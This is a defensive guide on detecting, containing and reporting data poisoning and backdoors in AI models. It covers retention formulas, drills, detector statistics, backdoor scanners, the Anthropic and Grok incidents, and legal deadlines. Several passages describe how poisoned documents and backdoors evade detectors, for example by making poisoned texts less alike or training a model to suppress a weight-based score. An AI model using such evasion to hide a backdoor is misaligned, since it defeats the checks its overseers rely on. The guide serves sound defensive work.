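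A company's existing security logs won't contain most of this. Microsoft points out that they cover events like network traffic and logins, while the signs of an AI incident include a burst of user complaints or unexpected behaviour after an update. Many organisations do not yet collect these signals.

For behaviour tests, the provider runs a fixed list of prompts on every release and stores the results. If a customer complains on day 49 that the model keeps recommending one odd product, the stored results may show that this began with the day-7 release. Staff should run each prompt several times, because answers vary, and keep the prompts out of the training data. They should put new prompts in a separate set so that the old results stay comparable. The tests will miss most backdoors, because staff won't know which triggers to include. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, for instance, looked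 normal on ordinary capability tests.

### How long to keep a clean copy

A clean copy is only useful if it still exists when someone discovers the corruption. The minimum retention period is:

**retention period ≥ detection delay + release interval**

The minimum includes the release interval because the last clean release may predate the poisoned documents by almost that long. This happens when the documents arrive just before a release and get into it, so the last clean release is the previous one. If they arrive just after a release, that release is clean, and when the poisoning is discovered it is only as old as the detection delay. For the invented provider, the minimum is 49 + 7 = 56 days.

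Assume that the provider was already making weekly releases before the incident, and that it made the day-0 release before the documents arrived. The retention period determines what it still has on day 49:

| Retention period | Oldest release still held | Releases held | Clean releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 21 | 5 | 0 |
| 49 days | Day 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 56 days | Day −7 | 9 | 2 |

With 30-day retention, every checkpoint the provider holds is poisoned, because it deleted the last clean one about nineteen days before learning it was needed. Keeping checkpoints for 49 days would have been enough here, but only because the documents happened to arrive after that day's release. A 30-day rule guarantees a clean copy only if staff find the corruption within 30 − 7 = 23 days.

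The same formula works for other copies, using the interval between them. If the provider copies its retrieval index every day, it needs to keep each copy for 49 + 1 = 50 days. It needs a clean dataset as well as a clean checkpoint, because without the dataset it can restore the old model but can't safely train the next one.

A 56-day retention period is the minimum for this incident but a poor general target, because nobody knows the detection delay in advance. To prepare for much longer delays, the provider could also keep every fourth release for a year. This would guarantee a clean copy for detection delays of up to 365 − 28 = 337 days, although restoring it could lose up to three more weeks of updates than restoring a weekly copy. Staff must also stop automatic deletion as soon as they suspect poisoning. Otherwise, a 56-day rule would delete the day −7 release on day 50 and the day 0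 release a week later, possibly before the investigation ends.

A checkpoint may need other files to run. Sotiropoulos recommends backing up system configurations and training datasets along with the model, and suggests that a small developer keep a copy of the software packages for each release. For a chatbot, the backup should include system prompts, the documents it retrieves from, and their embeddings (the numerical versions of text that the service searches). Sotiropoulos also warns that a reliable "known good state" is hard to maintain for models that learn continuously or change often. Sometimes no usable clean copy exists, and the provider has to train a new model.

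### Cost, privacy and protection

Storing the model's parameters is usually cheap. A release with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so nine such releases take up 1,260 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing all nine costs about $25 a month. Checkpoints from which the provider can resume training are several times larger because they include the training program's working state. Datasets can be larger still, but the provider can save space by storing only the changes between snapshots.

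Privacy is a bigger obstacle, especially for logs. Customers' prompts may contain medical details or trade secrets, and the longer a provider keeps them, the more a thief can steal. CoSAI recommends privacy controls on prompt logs and says developers should set retention objectives when they design the system. Sotiropoulos suggests automatic deletion under the retention policy, with regular audits to confirm it. This is sensible for chat logs, but if an engineer applies a 30-day deletion rule to the whole storage system, it will delete the clean checkpoints too.

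The provider can reduce the conflict by setting separate retention periods. For instance, it could delete the text of prompts and answers after 30 days but keep the time, account, model version and document identifiers for much longer. Staff could then work out which customers had used a poisoned release, though not what answers they had received. Training snapshots are harder to handle because they may contain personal information that someone has asked the provider to erase. Lawyers and engineers should agree in advance how to remove it from retained copies, and a new hash should be recorded after each removal.

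The copies also need protection from whoever attacked the original. Sotiropoulos recommends that large model providers keep their parameters in isolated storage, with access limited by role. Ideally, the account that runs training can add a new copy but can't overwrite or delete an old one. Otherwise the provider could lose both the live model and its backups if a single password is stolen.

### Exercising the plan

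CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises with changing scenarios, as well as hands-on drills and simulated attacks that include data poisoning. Each type of exercise reveals different faults.

A tabletop (discussion) exercise is inexpensive and quickly exposes disagreements over who may withdraw a release. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents a 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are using it to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real.

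Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and someone has to decide what happens to the system in the meantime. A discussion exercise is a good way to test the plan and to talk through other topics on Brennen's list for an incident policy, such as how to reproduce a reported fault, how to document the handling of evidence, and when to watch an attacker rather than intervene.

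Some exercise scenarios should involve accidents. In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. Victims may never notice or report poisoning, so the figures probably understate its share, but a faulty script is still a realistic way to start an exercise.

A technical restore drill tests whether the backups work, which a discussion exercise doesn't. Engineers build a working service in an isolated environment from a retained checkpoint, an index copy and the old settings, then run the behaviour tests and compare the results with the stored ones. The drill may reveal a missing software package or a lost encryption key. But the organiser usually tells the engineers which copy to restore, so the drill doesn't test whether they can work out which one is clean.

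In a drill with marked records, the organiser adds harmless documents, each containing a unique made-up code, to a test copy of the training pipeline and keeps a private list of them. The team has to notice the documents, trace the releases that used them and restore a version without them. The organiser can then use the list to count exactly what the team missed. The test pipeline must be separate from the real one, and staff can search for the codes afterwards to confirm that none leaked out of it. The drill's weakness is that made-up codes are easier to spot than a careful attacker's text.

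Few published exercise results are available for comparison. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, held its first AI exercise with companies in June 2024, when more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated incident. Participants interviewed for Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) expected attacks on AI systems to need a different playbook from a typical hack. Scale AI, an AI data company, hosted the second exercise, with more than 90 experts. It tested a draft playbook for cooperation between companies and governments, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. That page offers the scenarios for reuse but includes no response times or scores.

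### Measuring the response

CoSAI advises teams to measure their response times in drills. Four measures cover the main stages:

- **Time to detect** is the same as the detection delay.
- **Time to decide** runs from detection until someone with authority records a decision, such as withdrawing a release.
- **Time to trace** runs from detection until the team has a list of every affected release and customer model.
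- **Time to restore** runs from detection until a clean version has passed its tests and is ready for customers.

The last three all start at detection because the work overlaps. Engineers can begin tracing while managers are still deciding.

Suppose the invented provider runs a drill with 250 marked documents. Its test pipeline makes a release every day and includes stand-ins for the 40 customer models, 31 of which come from affected releases.

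| Measure | Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 24 hours | 31 hours | No |
| Time to decide | 2 hours | 5 hours | No |
| Time to trace | 8 hours, all 31 models | 6 hours, 28 models | No |
| Time to restore | 48 hours | 40 hours | Yes |

Tracing was the most serious failure, although the team was fast and found 90% of the models. In a real incident, three customers would have kept using a model that might carry a backdoor. An average score would hide this, so the provider should count tracing as failed whenever the list is incomplete.

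The organiser finds that nobody had entered a base release in the registry for the three missing models. The provider changes the registry to reject any new model without a base release, and fills in the old entries. The decision took too long because the head of operations was on a flight and the plan named no deputy, so the provider names one. The provider should not use the 31-hour detection time in the retention formula, because real poison may stay hidden far longer than documents full of made-up codes. It keeps the results, which an auditor may ask to see, and repeats the drill with new codes so that staff can't just search for the old ones.

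## Detecting a suspected incident and grading its severity

In real life, staff start from a signal that usually has several possible causes, most of them innocent, unlike in a drill, where the organiser knows there is something to find.

| Signal | Possible corruption | Common innocent cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed hash check | Someone replaced a checkpoint or setting | An approved update whose hash nobody recorded | Access logs and approvals |
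| Unusual data or labels | Poisoning, or a faulty script | A new supplier or topic | Source records for the whole batch |
| Changed test behaviour | Poison in the newest data, or an altered system prompt | Normal variation between answers | Repeat the tests, then run them on the previous release |
| Suspicious retrieved passage | A false document in the index | An outdated or badly written document | Who added it, and which answers used it |
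| Customer complaints | Any kind | Harder questions, or a misunderstanding | Rerun the logged prompt |
| Warning from a supplier | A corrupted dataset or base model | A version the provider never used | Lineage |

A failed hash check is the clearest of these signals because it proves that a file has changed. Complaints are the vaguest, but they can reveal problems that no automated check covers. CoSAI recommends collecting both automated alerts and reports from staff, users and vendors, and comparing them with ordinary security events such as logins. A changed checkpoint is much more worrying if a rarely used account logged in just before the change.

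CoSAI also suggests using language models to spot suspicious interactions, with strong security controls on those monitors. The monitors need these controls because they read the same text that may contain an attacker's instructions.

### Searching the training data

The simplest way to look for poison is to read a random sample. If the invented provider samples n of its 5 million new documents, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the 250 poisoned ones is about:

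**1 − (1 − n / 5,000,000)^250**

With a sample of 10,000, each poisoned document has a 0.2% chance of selection. The sample misses all 250 with probability 0.998^250, or about 61%, so it has only a 39% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the provider would have to sample about 60,000 documents, and reading them at one minute each would take 1,000 hours. Sampling also gets less practical as datasets grow, because the 250-document study found that the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same.

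The readers also have to recognise poisoned documents. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with research experience in language processing reviewed 600 documents. They flagged 83.3% and 56.7% of the documents from two older attacks on retrieval systems, but only 14.7% of those from a newer attack whose text was designed to read naturally. If readers recognised poisoned training documents at the 14.7% rate, the provider would have only a 36% chance of spotting at least one in a sample of 60,000 documents. It would have to read about 405,000 for a 95% chance.

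Software can check every document, but then false alarms become the problem. Suppose a corpus of about 5 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 238 poisoned documents and about 50,000 clean ones, so only one flagged document in 211 would be poisoned. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.005% for half the flagged documents to be poisoned.

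The detector is still useful because it cuts the number of documents to review a hundredfold and flags nearly all the poisoned ones. Staff can then sort the flagged documents by website and start with the sites that have an unusually high share of flags. They can also run a second detector on the flagged documents. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 226 poisoned documents and 500 clean ones remain, so nearly one in three is poisoned. In practice, two detectors often make some of the same mistakes, so the second will remove fewer clean documents than this.

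Providers should be careful with published figures for precision (the share of flagged items that are actually poisoned). *RAGuard* (2026) reports a test of a classifier that used only the wording of passages. Its precision was about 85% on one dataset, but the test used equal numbers of poisoned and genuine passages. The classifier caught about 23% of the poison on that dataset, and the results imply a false alarm rate of about 4%. At those rates, it would flag 57 of the invented provider's poisoned documents and about 200,000 clean ones. On a second dataset, it caught nearly half the poison, but with lower precision.

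### Searching a retrieval index

Attackers often add several similar documents about the same question, so that the service retrieves more than one of them. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to find them. It links each document to the ten most similar ones and keeps only the unusually strong links, then flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

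In tests on six document collections and nine attacks, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 1.9% of clean documents. It missed an average of 0% to 34% of poisoned documents, depending on the attack. When an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked made the poisoned documents less alike, it missed 96% of them. That change also made the attack less effective, cutting its average success rate with no defence in place from 49% to 39%.

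The software wrongly flagged 1.8% of the 2.68 million clean documents in one of the collections, or about 48,000, which is close to the 50,000 in the invented provider's case. Jin and colleagues deleted every flagged document, and the quality of answers hardly changed because other documents covered the same facts. Deleting without review is riskier for a hospital whose index has only one document on a rare drug.

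A provider can also check passages when a customer asks a question. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested. It can also identify the attacker's intended answer, so responders could search the logs for customers who received it. Settings chosen to limit false alarms kept the rate below 10%, but the best detection results came from different settings. Even at a 5% rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would have 50,000 false alarms daily.

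### Scanning a finished model

Searching the data doesn't help if the provider no longer has it, or if the model came from another developer. Scanners for finished models try to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present one from Microsoft, based on the finding that models with backdoors often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

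1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these may repeat poisoned training examples.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It places these pieces before ordinary prompts and measures the effect inside the model. With a real trigger, the model largely processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and unlike its normal answer.
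4. It takes the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. At that rate, a provider with 52 releases a year would get about ten false alarms annually.

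The models had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs access to the model's files, works best on fixed responses and should be one defence among several. The scanner's last step also requires knowing roughly what bad behaviour looks like, since Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code.

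The scanner may also miss backdoors whose training examples the model has not memorised. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a model they had backdoored in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own detection method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ, giving staff a ranked list to investigate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten prompts scored 0.74 for a model that reacted to obsessive Harry Potter fans and 0.34 for one triggered by a fixed string. Random order scored about 0.01 for both. The researchers deliberately included some topics close to the triggers in the prompt pool, so a provider with a less suitable pool might get worse results.

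A third approach examines the suspect model's weights without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model, and uses a few clean fine-tuned models to learn which changes are normal. In tests on two small models, the method's top candidate for the trigger was part of the real one in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models at first, and none after Khilar rescaled the scores. But an attacker who trained the model to keep this score low evaded detection every time without weakening the backdoor.

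Khilar's method also needs a base model that the provider can trust. The invented provider's 31 customer models came from releases trained on the poisoned documents. If a customer's model inherited a backdoor from its base, the backdoor wouldn't show up as a difference between the two. The provider would have to compare the customer's model with a release from before day 7, and Khilar didn't test the method on differences between whole releases.

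These weaknesses fit the experience of TrojAI, a research programme on AI backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), analysing parameters worked best on smaller models, while searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach but needed much more computation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did. A positive scan is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a model may still contain a backdoor after a negative scan.

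### Three faults and no attacker

Diagnosis can take weeks even when nobody is hiding the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 4 September |
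| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code that exposed an old compiler fault | 25–26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. On 29 August, a routine change to traffic distribution made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

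The complaints were also contradictory. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. The compiler fault depended on details such as which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and then fail. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

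Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. According to the public notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that it had identified the root causes.

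A hash check on the model's parameters would not have detected the faults, which were in the routing, configuration and software around the model. A backdoor could produce a similar pattern of complaints, with a few users reporting strange answers that nobody else can reproduce. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

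### A triage sequence

Triage is the first sorting of a suspected incident by cause and urgency. The sequence below starts with quick checks that rule out whole groups of causes. Before step 1, staff save copies of the suspect files, index and logs. If a model file came from outside, they also scan it for malware, because Microsoft warns that just loading a file can run any malicious code in it.

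1. **Reproduce the problem.** Rerun the reported prompts several times with the same model version, settings and retrieved passages. If the problem doesn't recur, keep the case open and look for similar reports.
2. **Compare hashes.** Check the model files, system prompts and settings against the stored values. A mismatch points to tampering or an unrecorded change, and the access logs may show which.
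3. **Remove the retrieved passages and any agent memory.** If the answers return to normal, examine those documents or memory entries.
4. **Run the same model files on a reference system with older, trusted software.** If the problem disappears, suspect a software fault.
5. **Test earlier releases.** If the problem began with a particular release, examine the data and training code that were new in it. The cause may be poisoning or an accident such as shifted labels.
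6. **Compare recent inputs with older ones.** If every release behaves as it always did on the fixed tests but customers' questions have changed, drift is the likely cause.

Drift comes last because it's easy to diagnose too soon. CoSAI lists poisoning as a possible cause of shifts in a model's inputs and outputs, so a drift alarm alone doesn't show that the cause is harmless.

Anthropic's case shows two weaknesses in this sequence. A fault that appears only under certain conditions may not recur on the reference system. Several causes may also be present at once, so staff should check after each fix whether the complaints have stopped.

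Finding a trigger doesn't prove that there was an attacker. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop similar weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, so responders should grade the incident by its possible harm and consider intent later.

### Grading severity

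CoSAI recommends triage by severity, the extent of the damage, regulatory exposure and the impact on customers. A provider could turn this into a scale with four scores:

| Score | Reach | Harm | Reversibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test system or a small share of answers | Poor or odd answers | Staff can restore a file or setting within hours | A person has checked one signal and cannot explain it |
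| 2 | One release or a few customers | Wrong answers that could cost customers money | Staff must withdraw a release and lose updates | Staff can reproduce the problem, or two independent signals agree |
| 3 | Several releases, or many customers | Danger to people, leaked secrets or an attacker's commands | Staff must retrain, or nobody can undo the harm | Staff have found the corrupted data or file |

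Staff add the scores for reach, harm and reversibility, using the worst outcome the evidence makes plausible. A total of 3 or 4 is low severity, 5 or 6 is medium, and 7 to 9 is high. A harm score of 3 always makes the incident high severity, so that a danger to one hospital's patients doesn't rank low because it affects only one customer. If confidence is 1, staff normally lower the result by one level. The final level determines who must be told.

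Suspicion alone justifies escalation, with no reduction for low confidence, in any of these situations:

- The harm score is 3.
- The corruption could spread before staff can confirm it, for example because a new release is due.
- Evidence or clean copies could disappear in the meantime.
- The people investigating lack the access or authority to settle the question.

Suppose on day 49 the invented provider's engineer has found the strange documents but hasn't yet shown that any release misbehaves. Reach is 3, harm is provisionally 2 and reversibility is 3, for a total of 8, which is graded high. Low confidence would normally reduce the grade to medium, but it stays high because customers are still fine-tuning models from the affected releases.

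Responders should update an incident's scores as the facts change. On this scale, Anthropic's routing error would have started as a low-severity incident, scoring 1 each for reach, harm and reversibility. By 31 August, its reach score would have risen to 3, making it medium severity. If the answers were bad enough to cost customers money, the total would have been 6, which is still medium.

The threshold for escalating also depends on what a false alarm costs. If p is the probability that the suspicion is right, escalation is worthwhile when:

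**p × damage avoided by acting now > cost of a false alarm**

If a false alarm costs $5,000 in staff time and acting now would avoid $250,000 in damage, the threshold is 2%. A single flag from the detector in the earlier example has a 0.5% chance of being right, so it should go to a reviewer first. A flag from both independent detectors has a 31% chance and should be escalated immediately.

### What CoSAI's sample playbooks leave out

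CoSAI's playbook for poisoned training data has two actions. First, software scans a dataset for unusual labels or shifts in the data, using a sample anomaly threshold of 0.85. Then a person reviews the scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. The playbook ends there whatever the person concludes, with no step for alerting anyone, pausing training or saving the data.

CoSAI's playbooks for agent memory and retrieval go much further:

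| Playbook | Containment | Alert | Repair | Final record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | None | None | None | None |
| Memory injection | Suspend access to the poisoned memory and isolate the session | AI security response team | Delete or relabel entries, and reset or retrain the agent if necessary | Yes |
| Poisoned tags on retrieved items | Temporarily remove the item from the index | Team that checks the tags | Correct the tags and rebuild the index | Yes |
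| Hidden triggers in memory or retrieval | Quarantine the suspicious records | Agent security team | Delete the records, update the index and reset the agent if necessary | Yes |

Part of the difference is deliberate. CoSAI labels the training data playbook as "detection" and the others as "incident-response", and its format lets one playbook start another. It also advises in general that every playbook include severity criteria, containment, recovery and communication. But a provider that copied the training data sample unchanged would have a serious gap. The invented provider's engineer could confirm the poisoning on day 49 and complete the playbook correctly while all seven releases stayed in use.

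The three longer playbooks call for isolating the suspicious material before alerting a team. This is sensible for a single document or memory entry, which staff can easily put back. Withdrawing a model affects every customer who uses it, so an engineer is less likely to do it without permission, and the playbook needs to include whom to ask.

The longer playbooks have a gap too: if the first check finds nothing suspicious, they end with no record of it. A provider should record dismissed suspicions as well, because a complaint that seemed trivial on day 10 might match another on day 30.

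The provider could fix the training data playbook by adding a decision after the manual review. If the reviewer suspects poisoning, the provider would save the dataset and the affected checkpoints, assign a severity level, alert the person responsible for that level and start the containment playbook. If the reviewer finds nothing, the provider would still record the scores, the reviewer's reasons and the releases that used the data.

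## Escalating: who decides, who must be told and by when

The new step in the poisoning playbook alerts the person responsible for the incident's severity level. It fails if nobody knows who that person is or they are asleep. Customers, regulators and other companies may also be entitled to a warning before anyone at the provider understands the problem.

### Who decides inside the provider

CoSAI's example matrix divides decisions among four roles. The incident commander directs the response. "Responsible" means doing the work, and "accountable" means having the final say.

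| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |

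The matrix gives one role the final say on each activity, which prevents many arguments. But it names no deputies or night cover, and has no column for the security team, customers or suppliers. It also has no row for smaller steps such as pausing training or blocking the next release. AI engineers both run the investigation and are accountable for it, which is a conflict of interest if their own script caused the damage.

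CoSAI advises organisations to adapt the matrix. The invented provider could fill the gaps like this:

| Decision | Who can make it at any hour | If that person doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a suspected incident | Any engineer on duty | Anyone else on duty |
| Pause training or block the next release | Any engineer on duty | Duty commander |
| Stop customers from fine-tuning a release | Duty commander | Second commander on the rota, after 15 minutes |
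| Withdraw a release | Head of operations | Named deputy after 15 minutes, then duty commander after 30 |
| Notify customers and authorities | Lawyer on duty | Duty commander, using approved templates |

Junior staff can take the steps that are cheap to undo. Suppose training uses 1,000 processors at an assumed $2 an hour each. An eight-hour pause then wastes at most $16,000. If the pause would avoid $250,000 in damage, it is justified under the escalation formula whenever the suspicion has more than a 6.4% chance of being right. When both independent detectors flagged a document, that chance was 31%, so the engineer could pause training without asking for permission. Someone more senior must decide whether to withdraw a release, but failing to respond within the time limit doesn't count as a refusal.

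Security and model teams are likely to disagree about weak evidence, because security staff learn to treat an unexplained change as hostile until they can explain it, while model engineers see odd outputs every week and most of them are insignificant. The provider could let either team impose a pause of up to four hours if it states what evidence would settle the question. The duty commander would then extend or lift the pause and record any objection. Either team could appeal to the head of operations, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal.

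The four-hour limit prevents a single analyst from blocking releases indefinitely. To avoid conflicts of interest, nobody who made or approved the suspect change should decide whether to lift the pause.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, disclosed two unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out.

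The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI published an explanation on the evening of 15 May, about a day and a half after the change. It said the new instruction called for a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's code review for prompts.

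xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

A day and a half is quick for a full explanation but slow for a first notice, since the odd answers were already public. The statement didn't include the person's identity or how they avoided the review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would stop someone from avoiding review the same way. Publishing the prompts does let outsiders spot a strange instruction, if the published text matches the text in use.

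Two months later, Grok had another fault with a different cause. According to xAI, a 7 July update to code upstream of the language model restored old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI gave its detailed account on 12 July and did not describe the change as unauthorised. A provider should therefore require approval for any code or text that shapes the model's input, including code that assembles the prompt.

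### How a warning gets lost between companies

Grok's users complained in public, where xAI's staff could easily see the complaints. But a hospital that gets a strange answer from its AI assistant will probably open a private support ticket, and the people who read it may know nothing about training data.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What its contract should oblige it to report |
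|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Logins, file access and changes to stored files | Whether a document is false or an answer is odd | Unexplained access to model files or datasets, or changes to them |
| Model provider | Training data, lineage and test results | How customers use the answers | Suspected corruption, with the affected releases and dates |
| Application provider | System prompts, retrieved passages and complaints from many users | The model's training data | Repeated unexplained answers, false documents in the index and warnings from its suppliers |
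| Customer | Which answers were wrong and who acted on them | Most of what happens inside the service | Harmful or inexplicable answers, with the prompt, time and model version |

Suppose a doctor reports that the hospital's AI assistant recommended an odd dose, and the application provider logs it as an ordinary model error. Two other hospitals report similar answers to different support staff, who also log them as model errors. Someone eventually asks the model provider whether it has had an outage, and it correctly says no. Everyone has acted honestly, but nobody has compared the three reports or asked whether the data was corrupted.

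CoSAI makes model developers and hosts responsible for the model's robustness and the infrastructure that runs it, and makes application developers and end customers responsible for detecting incidents. This is reasonable for incidents involving an application's own prompts and documents, but an end customer such as a hospital can't be expected to detect poisoning in training data it has never seen.

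In *Implementing CCM*, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on its general cloud controls, Theimer (2025) recommends that the provider and customer triage incidents together. The provider contributes information about possible sources, and the customer knows its data, settings and users. Theimer warns that poor communication between them delays containment.

The provider and customer should also know who leads the response. Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* cites an earlier Cloud Security Alliance division, in which the provider leads when the problem is in hosted software or its underlying platform, and the customer leads when it is in an application the customer built on that platform. They lead jointly when the customer rents basic infrastructure and the origin is unclear. A poisoned base model fits this division poorly, because the symptoms appear in the customer's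 application while the cause and most of the evidence are with the model provider. The contract could make the model provider the lead until it has ruled out its own releases as the cause.

The Carnegie Endowment found no widely accepted standard for dividing these duties and recommends that contracts include a notification matrix setting out who tells whom. It also notes that companies may hesitate to disclose incidents because of the cost, reputational damage and possible liability. A clause stating that an early warning is not an admission of fault would give them less reason to hesitate.

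Contractual deadlines also add up. A warning from a hospital to a cloud host takes three hand-offs, because it passes through the application provider and the model provider. If each contract allows 72 hours, the warning can take nine days without missing a deadline, and by then the invented provider will have published at least one more release. Six-hour deadlines would reduce the total to 18 hours. Each deadline should run from when a company first suspects an incident, and the company should forward the warning before it finishes its own investigation. Each contract should also name a contact who answers at night and require the relevant logs to be preserved.

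### Deadlines set by law and by government customers

Laws on incident reporting differ most in which events start the reporting period. Many deal with stolen personal data, interrupted services or physical harm, and a poisoned model may cause none of these before someone discovers the poisoning.

Cloud services that sell to US federal agencies generally need certification from FedRAMP, a government security programme. The deadlines in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* depend on the service's certification class. Class B is for low-impact services, Class C for moderate-impact services and Class D for high-impact services.

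Another American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet fully in force. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November.

In the table, "corruption alone" means corruption with no stolen data and no visible harm.

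| Rule | Who reports to whom | Main deadline | When the clock starts | Does corruption alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud provider to a national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month after the notification | When the provider is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred | Yes, if someone may have acted maliciously; an accident usually has to affect many users |
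| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisation in charge of the personal data to its data protection authority | 72 hours | When it becomes aware of a breach | Only if personal data are altered or lost and people are at risk |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Bank or other financial customer to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | At classification, subject to the 24-hour limit | Yes, if it is serious enough to count as major |
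| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider becomes aware of a serious incident | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | When the developer learns that its model was involved | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
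| FedRAMP, Class C | Provider to FedRAMP and affected agencies | 1 hour for the three highest impact ratings | When the provider has evaluated the incident as reportable | Yes, if it is likely to affect the integrity of federal customer data |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations to CISA | 72 hours, once in force | When the organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred | Depends on the final rule |
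| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | On discovery | Generally no |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models to the state | 72 hours | When the developer concludes that an incident has occurred | Probably not |

NIS2 is the most important of these for the invented provider. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* quotes the directive's general test, a "significant impact on the provision of their services". The European Commission's NIS2 regulation has specific tests for cloud services. A cloud provider must report if a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity of data related to its service, however few users it affects. If the cause is accidental, the provider must report when the compromise affects more than 5% of the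 service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. Other tests can also apply, including one for large financial losses. Model parameters and training data are plausibly "data related to the service", though the regulation doesn't mention them.

Once the provider is reasonably certain that something has compromised the data, it therefore needs only to suspect malice, not prove an attack, before it reports.

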